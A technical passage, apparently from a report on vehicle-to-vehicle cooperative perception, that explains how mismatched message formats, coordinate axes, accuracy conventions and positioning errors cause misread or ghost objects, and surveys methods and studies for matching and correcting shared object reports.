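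If 30% of vehicles have a radio and all the radios are compatible, the chance that two vehicles meeting at random can exchange messages is 9%. Splitting the equipped vehicles evenly between two incompatible kinds of radio halves that chance to 4.5%.

Suppose car A at the junction transmits over ITS-G5 and car B over LTE-V2X. An ego vehicle with only ITS-G5 receives A's report of a car at 30 m but not B's report of the same car at 34 m. It detects no contradiction, but it also cannot check A's report against B's. A car with both radios can worsen this loss of information if it omits objects that others have already reported, because it may have received those reports over LTE-V2X, which the ego vehicle lacks.

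### Message sets with the same purpose

Vehicles with the same radio may still use different message sets, such as Europe's CPM and the American SDSM (SAE J3224). China's T/CSAE 157 standard has a Sensor Sharing Message, which lists road users and obstacles separately. Todisco and colleagues also mention a Korean equivalent.

A receiver cannot work out an unfamiliar format from the message itself. ETSI's CPMs and SAE's messages both use UPER, a compact encoding that transmits values without field names, so the receiver needs the exact definition to know where each value ends. For example, a number that can range from 0 to 7 takes three bits. If a later edition extends the range to 15, the number takes four bits, and an old decoder misreads everything after it. The message therefore opens with a header that gives its type and protocol version, which lets the receiver pick the right decoder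 or discard the message.

Even with the right decoder for each, the CPM and the SDSM do not contain the same information:

| | CPM (2023) | SDSM (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of an object | Offset from the sender in steps of 1 cm | Offset from the sender in steps of 10 cm |
| Accuracy of position | 95% value in steps of 1 cm | One of 15 grades, from 1 cm to 500 m |
| Links between errors | Optional correlations | None |
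| Class | Several candidates, each with a percentage | One broad type with one percentage |
| Area the sensors cover | Optional description | None |

The last row matters most at the junction, because only a CPM lets roadside unit R report that the side road is free. An SDSM from R would just list no car there.

Awareness messages also differ. Europe's CAM gives the position of the middle of the car's front edge, while America's BSM gives that of the car's centre. For a car 4.5 m long, these points are 2.25 m apart. Both messages describe position uncertainty with an ellipse, which is at the 95% level in the CAM and normally at one standard deviation in the BSM.

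The time stamps also differ. European time stamps count milliseconds from the start of 2004, including the five leap seconds added between 2005 and 2016, while the BSM gives the milliseconds elapsed in the current UTC minute. Converting between them without accounting for the leap seconds introduces a 5-second error, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 69 m. Most receivers would reject such a message as stale or from the future.

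### Versions of one standard

The CPM itself changed a great deal between ETSI's 2019 analysis and the 2023 standard. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021), from a group of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations, records an intermediate stage because it proposes changes to the draft of the time. Several differences concern meaning:

- In the draft, a vehicle gave an object's position along its own axes, forwards and sideways. In 2023 it gives the position along axes that point east, north and up.
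- The consortium described an object's speed as relative to the sender. The 2023 standard requires speed relative to the ground, so a parked car has a speed of zero however fast the sender approaches it.
- The draft had a field for the point on the object that the distances referred to, and a score called object confidence. The 2023 standard replaces the score with perception quality, which it calculates differently.

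Mixing up the axes can cause large errors. Suppose a sender is driving on a compass heading of 35° and detects a car 30 m straight ahead. The offset is 30 m forwards and 0 m sideways in the old axes, but 17.2 m east and 24.6 m north in the new ones. A receiver that reads the old values as if they were in the new axes places the car 30 m due east of the sender, nearly 28 m from its true position. The two systems agree when the sender is driving due east, so a trial on an east-west road could miss the fault.

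The draft revision of early 2026 will bring more changes. Cars stay on the road for many years, so receivers will have to keep reading old editions alongside new ones.

### What the numbers refer to

The same number can mean different things in two systems that use the same message format. For a vehicle, ETSI measures every offset from the point on the ground below the middle of the front edge. A roadside unit sets its own reference point. If a sensor sits on a trailer, the sender has to describe the trailer, the hitch and the angle between them, because the trailer turns separately from the vehicle pulling it.

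Angle conventions also differ. Compass headings are measured clockwise from north, but the angles of objects in a CPM are measured anticlockwise from east, so a compass heading of 35° becomes 55°. ETSI also distinguishes the direction a vehicle points from the direction it moves. These are normally the same, but they are 180° apart when a car reverses, so a receiver that confuses them will expect a car backing out of a drive to move the opposite way.

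The CPM gives each object a measurement time relative to the message's reference time. If the sender transmits an estimate fused from several measurements, this is the time to which it has predicted the object's state, not the time when a sensor last saw the object. For example, a sender that lost sight of a car half a second ago and has extrapolated its state since then can attach a fresh time stamp. The receiver then cannot tell from the time stamp how old the last measurement is, so it cannot correct for its age.

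Object classes also do not convert cleanly between formats. A CPM may list an object as 60% passenger car and 30% light truck, but a converter to the SDSM has to report it as "vehicle" with a single percentage, and both 60% and 90% are defensible. If two converters choose differently, one observation will look like two conflicting observations.

### How a sender states its accuracy

Accuracy deserves the most attention, because the ego vehicle uses it both to weight reports and to decide whether they conflict. The CAR 2 CAR report divides accuracy into precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, and trueness, which is how close their average is to the real value. A covariance matrix describes only precision. A camera that always places objects 2 m too far left can have excellent precision, and its stated covariance will not show the receiver this error.

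The consortium compared five ways to transmit the uncertainty of an object's position and speed in two dimensions. The full matrix has 16 entries, of which 10 are distinct.

| Option | What the sender transmits |
| --- | --- |
| Full covariance | All 10 values, about 150 bits |
| Block covariance | 6 values, without the links between position and speed |
| Variances | 4 values, without any links |
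| LDL decomposition | The full matrix split into factors with smaller ranges, about 110 bits |
| Standard deviations and correlations | 10 values, about as compact as the LDL version |

It tested the options with a simulated car that followed another and tracked it with radar and lidar, running each variation 50 times. All the options gave uncertainty regions of about the same size, which covered the true state about equally well. But the LDL version was several times closer to the original matrix than the block version or the variances alone. The consortium nevertheless recommended standard deviations with optional correlations, because an engineer can tell at a glance whether a standard deviation is plausible, but not whether an LDL factor is. The 2023 standard has the same structure, though it transmits 95% values. Even the compact versions take nearly 14 bytes, while Todisco and colleagues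 count 13 bytes for a whole basic object, so senders have a strong incentive to leave correlations out.

The simulation probably understates how much precision is lost when the sender transmits only the variances. The consortium's illustration has three quantities, one of which depends strongly on another. A calculation from its figures shows that the region holding 95% of the samples becomes about three times as large without the covariances.

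The change of axes in 2023 made correlations more important. Suppose a sensor looks straight ahead and measures an object's distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and its sideways position with a standard deviation of 2 m. Along the car's own axes these errors are independent, so the two standard deviations describe them completely. If the car is heading north-east, the same uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.46 m to the east, 1.46 m to the north and a correlation of −0.88. Without the correlation, the receiver treats the uncertainty as a circle instead of a thin ellipse. It then gives the accurate distance measurement about an eighth of the weight it should have, and the poor sideways measurement nearly twice as much as it should have.

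Even experts can get the units wrong. The report includes a matrix calculated for an object at 2,300 m, but the result is correct only for 2,300 cm.

### One misread number

The consortium's proposed wording asked senders for a standard deviation "to a pre-defined confidence level (e.g., 95 %)", which confuses a standard deviation with a confidence bound. Along one axis, a 95% bound is 1.96 times the standard deviation. For an ellipse meant to contain 95% of positions in a plane, the factor is 2.45. Software that overlooks these factors will still produce plausible numbers.

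Assume that cars A and B at the junction have detected the same car. Their reports of 30 m and 34 m each have a standard deviation of 1 m, or 1.96 m as transmitted. The usual way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the ego vehicle reads B's accuracy correctly but misreads A's, perhaps because A's message came in another version:

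| How the ego vehicle reads A's accuracy | Assumed standard deviation of A | Weight of A | Combined position | Stated standard deviation of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly | 1.00 m | 50% | 32.0 m | 0.71 m |
| 95% value taken for a standard deviation | 1.96 m | 21% | 33.2 m | 0.89 m |
| Standard deviation taken for a 95% value | 0.51 m | 79% | 30.8 m | 0.45 m |

Both misreadings produce a result with an actual standard deviation of 0.82 m. The first wastes information but does not overstate the accuracy of the estimate, since the ego vehicle assumes 0.89 m. The second causes the ego vehicle to treat its estimate as almost twice as accurate as it is.

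Misreading both reports does more harm, because it can create a contradiction or hide one. If two reports each have a standard deviation of 1 m, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 m, so a gap of 4 m is 2.8 standard deviations, which is suspicious. If the ego vehicle mistakes both 95% values for standard deviations, it calculates the gap as only 1.4 standard deviations, which looks like ordinary noise. If it mistakes both standard deviations for 95% values, it calculates 5.5 and will be almost certain that there are two cars.

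Some senders report no accuracy, or have one that the message format cannot express. ETSI's field for the uncertainty of an object's speed stops at 1.26 m/s. In the CAR 2 CAR simulation, the radar measured sideways speed with a standard deviation of 1.93 m/s, which would need a 95% value of 3.8 m/s. Tracking over time reduces such errors, but a newly detected object may still exceed the limit. The next code after 1.26 means that the accuracy is unavailable. A decoder that treats this code as a number would read it as 1.27 m/s, making a speed of unknown accuracy appear fairly accurate. A receiver that recognises the code still has to assume an uncertainty. Assuming a large one nearly excludes the report, while assuming a small one may let it outweigh more accurate reports.

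### Gateways

A gateway receives messages using one radio or format and forwards their content using another. It may be a roadside unit with two radios, or a server that vehicles reach through the mobile network. 5GAA reports pilots of the server approach in cities including Atlanta, Malaga and Berlin. The pilots included warnings about pedestrians and cyclists and worked across several service providers and mobile operators. 5GAA promotes the technology, and its demonstrations are better evidence that the systems can connect than that the data keep their meaning.

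A gateway that only changes the radio technology can forward the original message with its signature, but one that translates the content invalidates that signature and has to sign the new message itself. The ego vehicle can then verify who translated the report but not who made it. A fault in the gateway also affects every report that passes through it. If the ego vehicle receives a sender's report both directly and through the gateway, it may count one observation as two unless the gateway preserves the sender's identity and the identifiers of the reported objects.

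Translating a CPM into an SDSM discards anything the SDSM has no field for, including correlations, second candidates for an object's class, and R's report of free space. It also makes the stated accuracy coarser, because the SDSM uses fixed grades that include 1 m, 2 m and 5 m. A's 1.96 m becomes 2 m with almost no loss. But the gateway must round 2.1 m up to 5 m to avoid overstating the accuracy, which reduces the report's weight in fusion by more than 80%.

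Translating in the opposite direction loses less information but adds precision that the original report lacked. A grade of 2 m becomes a 95% value of 2.00 m, which implies that the uncertainty was measured to the nearest centimetre. The gateway must also leave the description of sensor coverage blank, and receivers must not take the blank to mean that the sender saw the whole area. Gateways should mark translated reports so that receivers can treat their accuracy with caution.

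### What interoperability tests check

ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) sets out nine tests for equipment that sends and receives CPMs. In most of them, one station transmits over a nearly empty channel to another in clear view less than 100 m away, and the tester checks what the receiver has stored.

In the basic test, the decoder must recover the value the sender put in each field, and the sender may fill the fields with random data. Other tests check whether the receiver interprets the data correctly. In one, the sender reports an object 8 m to the east and 5 m to the south, and if the sender is a vehicle, its heading is 35°. A receiver that swaps the axes or assumes that they turn with the vehicle will put the object in the wrong place. Another test checks whether the receiver correctly determines which areas the sender can see.

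In one test, which concerns accuracy, a sender without suitable sensor data of its own uses a prescribed covariance matrix in which the variance of the eastward position is 0.761 m². The standard deviation is then 0.87 m, and the message should contain 1.96 times that, or 1.71 m. A receiver that took 1.71 m for the standard deviation would reconstruct a variance of 2.92 m², nearly four times too large, and fail the test. The specification for this test contradicts itself about vertical acceleration, which one sentence excludes and the next lists among the components to include.

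ETSI also tests whether a receiver can infer how a sender divides objects among messages, which a CPM does not state explicitly. A sender with too many objects for one message can split them by area instead of by urgency. If it does so and reports every object in its list, a single message contains all its objects for an area, so a missing object is more informative. In the test, the sender has 25 to 35 objects in its list and switches methods partway through, and the receiver must detect the change.

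Passing these tests is good evidence that two products read the 2023 CPM in the same way. The tests do not cover the SDSM, older drafts or gateways. They also check only whether the receiver reconstructs what the sender transmitted, so a sender that systematically understates its errors passes as long as the receiver recovers the understated values.

### Neural-network features from different makers

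Messages are harder to interpret when vehicles share neural-network features instead of object lists. A typical feature map is a grid laid over the road, with a list of numbers in each cell. The meanings of these numbers come from training and are not documented. *INTACT*, a paper on exchanging features between unlike vehicles, notes that one car may have lidar and another only cameras, their networks may have different designs, and their makers may have trained them for different purposes. The resulting features differ in both dimension and distribution, according to *CoDS* (2025). One car might send 64 numbers per cell where another expects 256. Even if the sizes match, a value that marks the edge of a car in one network may mean nothing in the other.

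A maker can retrain its encoder so that its features fit those of the other vehicles. HEAL takes roughly this approach, first training a common base with identical vehicles and then adapting each new type to it. *HeteroPROMPT* (2026) argues that this requires repeated retraining and access to the newcomer's model parameters, which makers may not want to share. Its proposed system tries to infer what kind of sensor a newcomer has from the features the newcomer sends, without proprietary information about the sensor or the model.

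Another option is to leave the encoders unchanged and add an adapter, a small network that converts one maker's features into another's. If every maker needs an adapter for each of the others, ten makers need 90 adapters. *GT-Space* (2026) instead has each maker train a single adapter into a common feature space, so ten makers would need ten. The space is built from the true positions and properties of objects in the training data, so it does not favour any maker's sensors. However, all makers would have to agree on the space and keep it stable. It would in effect be another message standard with the same problem of versions, and engineers could not read its fields.

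Adapters also lose information. *CoDS* warns that forcing features into another distribution is vulnerable to noise from the mismatch. In *INTACT* (2026), the ego vehicle retrieves only selected evidence from the other car instead of converting whole feature maps. Translation errors are hard to trace in all such systems. An engineer can check a position from a gateway by comparing two numbers, but a feature distorted by an adapter may only make the receiver detect a car slightly less often.

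Object lists avoid the problem because a box on the road has the same meaning in every network, provided that both sides agree on the points discussed above. *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (2026) uses boxes as the common interface. The receiver turns each box back into features, using its own view of the scene, and fuses them as if they had been sent as features. A car from an unknown maker can join without further training.

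The resulting loss of accuracy is easiest to judge in *From Features to Reference Points* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compares what the ego vehicle gains from different kinds of data shared by another vehicle. The comparison uses M³CAD, a cooperative driving dataset with 204 sequences. The tracking score is higher when the ego vehicle follows more objects with fewer mistakes, and the planning error is the average distance between its planned path and the reference path.

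| What the other vehicle shares | Tracking score | Planning error | Maximum data rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.254 | 0.401 m | 0 |
| Object positions | 0.671 | 0.300 m | 53 KB/s |
| Positions and velocities | 0.698 | 0.307 m | 88 KB/s |
| Positions and sizes | 0.690 | 0.232 m | 106 KB/s |
| Features for individual objects (UniV2X) | 0.697 | 0.221 m | 4,693 KB/s |
| Full feature maps (M³CAD's own method) | 0.812 | 0.234 m | 200,000 KB/s |

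Sharing positions alone improved tracking about three quarters as much as sharing full feature maps. In practice, only about ten objects had to be sent at a time, which took around 3 KB/s. Full feature maps would need 1.6 gigabits per second for one sender, eight times the peak rate of 802.11bd. Even the features for individual objects would need about 38 megabits per second, more than the 27 that ITS-G5 offers at best.

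Some results were worse with shared object lists than without sharing. The average error in locating tracked objects was 0.684 with shared positions, compared with 0.495 without sharing and 0.490 with full feature maps. Predictions of how other road users would move were also slightly worse with shared positions than without sharing.

The evidence about different makers is weaker still, because Zhu and colleagues only simulated them. They deleted some of the true objects and added false ones to imitate detectors of varying quality. The tracking score was 0.706 with a perfect sender, 0.697 when the sender missed 60% of the objects, and 0.692 when half as many false objects were added instead. These drops are surprisingly small, given that a vehicle without any sender scored only 0.254. Part of the gain may come from having trained the network with shared positions, which is how the team explain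 a smaller improvement in mapping.

When both vehicles have the same network, they can send features along with the object list. Zhu and colleagues found that sending features for the ten most confident objects raised the score from 0.671 to 0.698, and that sending more lowered it. A practical system could therefore use features between cars of the same make and object lists for everyone else. However, the simulated senders never used the wrong axes, reference point or measure of accuracy, which are the most likely mistakes in an object list from another maker.

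## Matching reports to real objects

Once the ego vehicle has correctly decoded several object lists, it knows where each sender placed each object and when, but it must still work out how many objects there are. If it fails to group two reports of one car, it creates a ghost object, a second car that does not exist. If it groups reports of two different cars, it records only one car, usually somewhere between their true positions.

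### Bringing reports to the same moment

Reports differ in age, so the ego vehicle first predicts every object forward to a common time. The simplest prediction assumes constant speed and direction: a car measured τ seconds ago at position p with speed v is now at p + vτ. The uncertainty grows too. If the errors in position and speed are independent, with standard deviations σp and σv, the variance of the predicted position is

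σp² + τ²σv² + q(τ),

where q(τ) covers any braking or accelerating since the measurement. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CoAnchor*, predict objects in this way, with a q that increases with the delay.

Take a report with σp = 1 m and σv = 0.5 m/s, and suppose that cars typically brake or accelerate at 2 m/s², so that q(τ) is the square of ½ × 2 × τ²:

| Age of the report | Standard deviation after prediction |
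| --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 1.00 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.03 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 4.2 m |

Delays of a few tenths of a second matter little once the ego vehicle has corrected for them, but lost messages sometimes cause gaps of a second or two, which matter a lot.

Assuming that a car keeps a constant direction works poorly at a junction. After one second, a car turning at 30 km/h on a curve of 10 m radius is 3.4 m from its predicted straight-line position. The tracker in *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) assumes a constant rate of turn instead. Senders could also predict the motion themselves and transmit the predictions, but *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) found that this required about 40 KB/s, compared with 3.5 KB/s for sending detected objects, without a substantial gain in accuracy.

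### Placing reports on the same map

A CPM gives each object's position as an offset from the sender, so errors in the sender's own position and heading carry over to the object's position on the map. In *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception*, Shan, Narula and colleagues (2022) stress that the conversion must include the uncertainty in both stations' position and heading, as well as the sensors' uncertainty.

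For example, suppose a sender detects a car 50 m away. The standard deviations of its errors are 1 m in each direction for the sensor, 2 m in each direction for its own position, and 1 degree for its heading. Along the line of sight, the car's converted position has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or 2.2 m. Across the line of sight, the heading error contributes another 0.87 m, so the standard deviation is √(1 + 4 + 0.87²), or 2.4 m. An ego vehicle that used only the object's stated accuracy would assume 1 m in both directions.

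The ego vehicle's position error matters when it compares a report with what its own sensors see, but cancels out when it compares two senders' reports, because the error shifts both by the same amount. Part of the senders' satellite positioning error may also cancel out. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) attributes these errors, which are metres in size and change over time, to blocked satellites, reflected signals and the atmosphere. The atmospheric error is nearly the same for two cars on one street, but the error from reflected signals is not.

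### Measuring how well two reports fit

The ego vehicle has to measure the gap between two reports relative to their expected errors. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariance matrices P₁ and P₂, it is

d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ (P₁ + P₂)⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂).

In one dimension, d² is the squared gap between the two reports divided by the sum of their variances. The ego vehicle treats two reports as a possible match only if d² is below a threshold, called a gate. If both reports describe the same object and their errors are normally distributed, d² is below 3.84 in 95% of cases when one quantity is compared, and below 5.99 when two are. A designer can choose another confidence level, as *Enhancing Track Management Systems with Vehicle-To-Vehicle Enabled Sensor Fusion* (2024) does, which changes the threshold.

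At the junction, A places the car 30 m up the side road and B places it at 34 m:

| Errors the ego vehicle assumes for each sender | Variance of the gap | d² | Chance of a gap this large if there is one car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m from the sensors | 2 m² | 8.0 | 0.5% |
| 1 m from the sensors, 2 m from positioning | 10 m² | 1.6 | 21% |

Both rows use the same reports and differ only in what the ego vehicle assumes about the senders' positioning. In the first row the reports fail the gate, so they appear to describe two cars or to contradict each other, while in the second they agree.

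A more generous error allowance makes the ego vehicle more likely to merge two cars into one. The gate accepts gaps of up to 2.8 m in the first row, and in the second up to 6.2 m, which is more than the distance between two cars in neighbouring lanes. If the side road held two queued cars 7 m apart, and A reported one and B the other, their reports would pass the wider gate about 40% of the time, and the ego vehicle could treat them as one car. A narrower gate is more likely to split one car into two. Even with perfectly stated errors, a 95% gate rejects one true match in twenty, so a vehicle that checks 20 true pairs per round splits one of them on average.

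Comparing speeds helps because a constant positioning error does not affect them. Suppose A reports its car as stationary and B reports 3 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. Speed then adds 9/0.5, or 18, to d². Even with the larger position errors, the total is 19.6, far above 5.99, so either there are two cars or one of the speeds is wrong.

Another option is to compare tracks over time. *Data Association Between Perception and V2V Communication Sensors* (2021) averages the distance between two tracks over their recent history. Averaging reduces random noise but does not correct a constant error, such as a sender's position always being 3 m off.

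The distance also favours vague reports. Suppose one report lies 2 m from a track with a combined variance of 2 m², and another lies 3 m away with a combined variance of 10 m². The first has a d² of 2 and the second 0.9, so the vaguer report ranks as the better match. Comparing probability densities corrects for this, because a vague report spreads its probability over a longer stretch of road. The densities are 0.10 and 0.08 per metre, so the closer, more precise report ranks first.

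### Choosing among several possible matches

When cars stand close together, a report may pass the gate for more than one of them. Suppose the ego vehicle's sensors track two queued cars at 20 m and 27 m, and a sender whose satellite position is 5 m off reports the same two cars at 25 m and 32 m. A greedy method takes the closest remaining pair each time. It matches 27 m with 25 m, which leaves 20 m and 32 m, and these are too far apart to pass any sensible gate. The ego vehicle then counts three cars, at 20 m, about 26 m and 32 m. An optimal method minimises the total distance over all pairs. It matches 20 m with 25 m and 27 m with 32 m, for a total of 10 m instead of 14 m, and the ego vehicle correctly counts two cars.

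For two lists, the Hungarian algorithm finds the optimal assignment quickly. With three or more senders, the problem is NP-hard (Wolf, Wolff and colleagues, 2025, *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization*), so no known method for finding the optimal assignment stays fast as the problem grows. The difficulty comes from the number of possible groups of reports. If each of three senders reports ten objects, and a group may contain at most one report from each, there are 1,330 possible groups. With six senders there are nearly 1.8 million.

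Practical systems therefore use approximate methods. A greedy method for many senders sorts all pairs of reports by distance and groups them from the closest up, never putting two reports from the same sender in one group. An early version skipped a pair if both reports already belonged to groups, so reports about one car could end up split across several small groups. Wolf and colleagues added a step that merges such groups.

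Another proposed method needs no distance threshold. Each report starts as its own group. The program then visits the reports in turn and randomly chooses whether to leave each one where it is, split it off, move it to another group, or merge its group with another. It is more likely to choose actions that make the overall grouping more plausible. The program stores every grouping it passes through, so the ego vehicle gets several candidate groupings instead of one. The computing time grows with the square of the number of reports.

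Whether two reports plausibly describe the same car depends on missing reports as well as on distance. Suppose A and B each have a 90% chance of detecting any car on the side road. If there are two cars, A must have detected only one and B only the other, which has a probability of 0.8%. If there is one car, the probability that both detect it is 81%. With the stated 1 m errors, the formula gives one car about nine times the likelihood of two, although the gate alone indicates two. If the chance of detection is only 50%, two cars are 2.7 times as likely as one.

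So the ego vehicle needs to know how well each sender could see the road, but this information is optional in a CPM. The formula also treats the errors of different reports as independent, although a sender's positioning error affects every object it reports.

### Why object identifiers do not settle the matter

Each object in a CPM has an identifier that is meaningful only within one sender's messages. ETSI has every sender pick a random number from 0 to 65,535 for each new object, so A may label the car 512 while B labels it 40,007. B may also use 512 for a bicycle.

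Shan and colleagues use identifiers to avoid repeating the matching for every message from the same sender. Each track in the ego vehicle has a list of aliases, which are pairs of a sender and the number under which that sender reports the object. The ego vehicle works out the match by probability once, stores the alias, and assigns later reports with the same pair directly to the track. This saves computation, but a wrong first match will persist. As they describe the rule, a track can have only one alias from each sender. If a sender loses an object and finds it again under a new number, the ego vehicle therefore has to delete the old alias, or it may create a duplicate track.

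The shortcut stops working whenever a sender changes its pseudonym, because ETSI requires the sender to then report all its objects as new under new identifiers. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could use the unchanged identifiers to link the old pseudonym to the new one. The ego vehicle can no longer use any of the aliases from that sender and has to match each of the sender's objects again by position and motion.

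### Ghost objects in simulation

The most direct evidence on how often matching fails comes from two simulation studies at the Universidad Miguel Hernández de Elche in Spain. The first, *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), was done with Toyota and simulated a 5 km highway with two lanes in each direction, 60 vehicles per kilometre and speeds of up to 120 km/h. It varied the penetration rate from 0 to 100% over more than 1,000 ten-second simulations.

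Every vehicle had five sensors with a range of 200 m, and other vehicles could block their view. Every CAV broadcast all the objects it detected every 100 milliseconds, and a radio model determined which messages got lost. The team tested two levels of sensing noise and two levels of satellite error:

| Source of error | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor, position of an object 100 m away | 0.1 m | 5 m |
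| Satellite position of the sender | 0.5 m | 2 m |

The ego vehicle grouped reports with the greedy method, including the merging step, and fused each group by covariance intersection, a cautious rule for combining estimates. A real vehicle counted as known if the fused picture had an object within 5 m of it. A fused object counted as a ghost if no real vehicle was within 5 m of it.

When sensing and satellite positioning errors were both low and only 30% of vehicles were equipped, the ego vehicle was aware of over 88% of the vehicles up to 300 m away. With 50% equipped, it was aware of over 97%. High sensing noise reduced awareness by 10% to 24%, to at most about 80%. The larger satellite positioning error reduced it by only about 2%.

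Satellite error hardly affected awareness, but it considerably increased the number of ghosts at both levels of sensing noise. Equipping more vehicles added few ghosts on average when the sensors were accurate but many when they were poor, especially with the larger satellite error. The positions of correctly found vehicles also became less accurate as more vehicles were equipped. With high sensing noise, the worst 5% of those within 50 m of the ego vehicle were more than 4 m off.

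In the second study, Mohammadisarab and colleagues held penetration at 50% and counted the objects in each 50 m band of distance from the ego vehicle. With accurate sensors and a satellite error of 2 m, the ego vehicle found on average one object too many per band, and with poor sensors about four too many. At 60 vehicles per kilometre, a band holds only about six vehicles, counting those ahead and behind. When the ego vehicle relied on its own sensors, without radio, noise cut the share of nearby vehicles it knew about from 71% to 50%.

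Some ghosts appeared even with accurate sensors and a small satellite error. Most were close to the ego vehicle, and none were beyond the 200 m range of its own sensors. The team traced them to the clustering rule, which allows only one track per sender in a group. If the ego vehicle has already grouped its own track of a car with a track from sender X, a second nearby track in X's message stays alone and becomes an extra object. The rule works when X reports each car once and the first track was the right one. If the first track joined the group by mistake, it keeps the correct one out.

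These rates come from a fairly crude matcher that compared distances in metres and ignored the stated accuracy of each report, so a method based on Mahalanobis distance might do better. The count of ghosts also includes real vehicles that the ego vehicle placed more than 5 m from their true positions. However, the 5 m limit inflates the awareness figures, since it accepts a car placed 4.9 m to the side, which is in the wrong lane. The simulation also assumed perfectly synchronised measurements and had no junctions or pedestrians.

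A common defence against ghosts is to wait for repeated measurements. In the *Multi-Observer* study, an unmatched measurement starts a tentative track, which the system confirms only after a set number of matching measurements. Under ETSI's default rules, a sender reports a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h about every 0.3 seconds, so the third report arrives about 0.6 seconds after the first. In that time, the ego vehicle in the example covers 8 m of the 60 m it has left. Waiting removes ghosts caused by a single bad measurement, but not those caused by a sender's positioning error, which can last for many messages.

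### Estimating a sender's position error

The ego vehicle can estimate the sender's positioning error instead of assuming a large one. The error shifts every object in a message by the same amount, so the ego vehicle can find it by comparing the reported position of an object they both see with its own measurement. It can then correct the positions of the objects it cannot see.

Sun, Huang and Cao (2026), in *CoMET*, tested this on V2X-Seq, a set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside units. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system finds more of the real vehicles with fewer false ones. Under their strictest version, AP@0.7, a detected box counts only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the space the two cover together. The scores are averages over delays of 0 to 400 milliseconds:

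| How the ego vehicle placed the roadside unit's objects | AP@0.7 |
| --- | --- |
| Without using them | about 62 |
| With the positions available while driving | 63.2 |
| With *CoMET*'s correction | 66.6 |
| With corrections derived afterwards from human annotations | 69.5 |

Without the correction, the roadside unit provided almost no benefit. Delay did less harm. With the correction, raising the delay from 0 to 400 milliseconds lowered the score by only 1.7 points.

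*CoMET* matches the ego vehicle's objects to the received ones with the Hungarian algorithm and keeps only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour and less than 2.5 m apart. It estimates the shift as the average offset of these pairs. A single message is weak evidence because messages contained about three such pairs on average, and 38% contained none. The shift changes slowly, so *CoMET* tracks it across messages with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and weights each new measurement by its accuracy. When no shared objects are in view, it keeps the last estimate and increases the uncertainty. Estimates from single messages were off by more than 1 m in 4% of cases without delay and 9% with a 400-millisecond delay. The tracked estimate was off by that much in 2% of cases, with or without the delay.

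Suppose the ego vehicle at the junction can see several parked cars that A and B also report. If comparing its own measurements with the reports shows that A places everything 1.8 m too close to the junction and B places everything 1.9 m too far from it, the corrected reports are 31.8 m and 32.1 m, which fit one car. If the comparison shows no shift for either sender, the gap stays at 4 m. With a remaining position error of 0.4 m for each sender, d² is 16/2.32, or 6.9, which again fails the 95% gate and points to two cars. An ego vehicle that allowed for 2 m of positioning error instead of estimating each sender's shift could not have told these cases apart.

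The scores need some caution because the data set's reference offsets are faulty. Sun and colleagues found that they are exactly zero in 28% of the test messages, nearly always because there was no shared object from which to calculate an offset. The official true positions of objects that only the roadside unit saw depend on these offsets, so the evaluation penalises a correct shift in such messages. *CoMET* still did better than uncorrected fusion under two other references. Another limitation is that the sender was a fixed roadside unit. A moving car's heading error rotates its reports as well as shifting them, and *CoMET* estimates only the shift.

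Simulations can understate the benefit of such corrections. In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026), random position errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 m reduced AP from 90 to 85. Correcting each car's position against a roadside unit raised the score by only about one point at any error level up to 0.6 m. The study attributes this to the simulated roadside unit's exact position, which the fusion network could already rely on. According to *V2VLoc* (2025), random noise also imitates real position errors poorly, since real errors depend on the surroundings. *V2VLoc* replaces satellite positioning with a neural network that estimates a car's position from its lidar scan, and the car transmits that position with a confidence value. The network must first be trained on data from earlier drives through the same place.

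### Position and delay errors together

Correcting position errors accurately depends on matching objects correctly. Li and colleagues examined a case in which CoAlign, a popular correction method, went wrong mainly because of one mismatched pair of objects. Removing that pair visibly improved the alignment of the whole scene.

Chaining separate corrections made results worse in some tests. On V2V4Real, which contains real recordings from two vehicles, a method that corrects only for delay scored 78.8 on AP@0.5 (the same measure with a 50% overlap) at a delay of 100 milliseconds. Adding CoAlign in front of it lowered the score to 73.2, even with no added position error. With added errors of 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees, the chain scored 60.7, below the 62.2 that the ego vehicle scored without using any messages.

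*CoAnchor* repeatedly checks its matches instead. It compares objects at the time of the old measurement by position, speed and arrangement relative to neighbours. It estimates the sender's shift and rotation from the matched pairs, then predicts the sender's objects forward to the present and compares each matched one with what the ego vehicle sees now. Pairs that disagree get less weight in a second estimate of the shift and rotation. *CoAnchor* also keeps unmatched objects, so a car that only the sender can see is not lost.

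With a delay of 200 milliseconds and the same position errors, this scored 67.0, compared with 61.0 for the chain and 59.9 for *CoAnchor*'s own detector without messages. Without errors it scored 77.7, so even the best correction lost more than half of the benefit of cooperation. The system corrects neural-network features as well as object positions, so these scores do not apply directly to cars that exchange only object lists. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its constant-speed prediction may be inadequate for longer delays.

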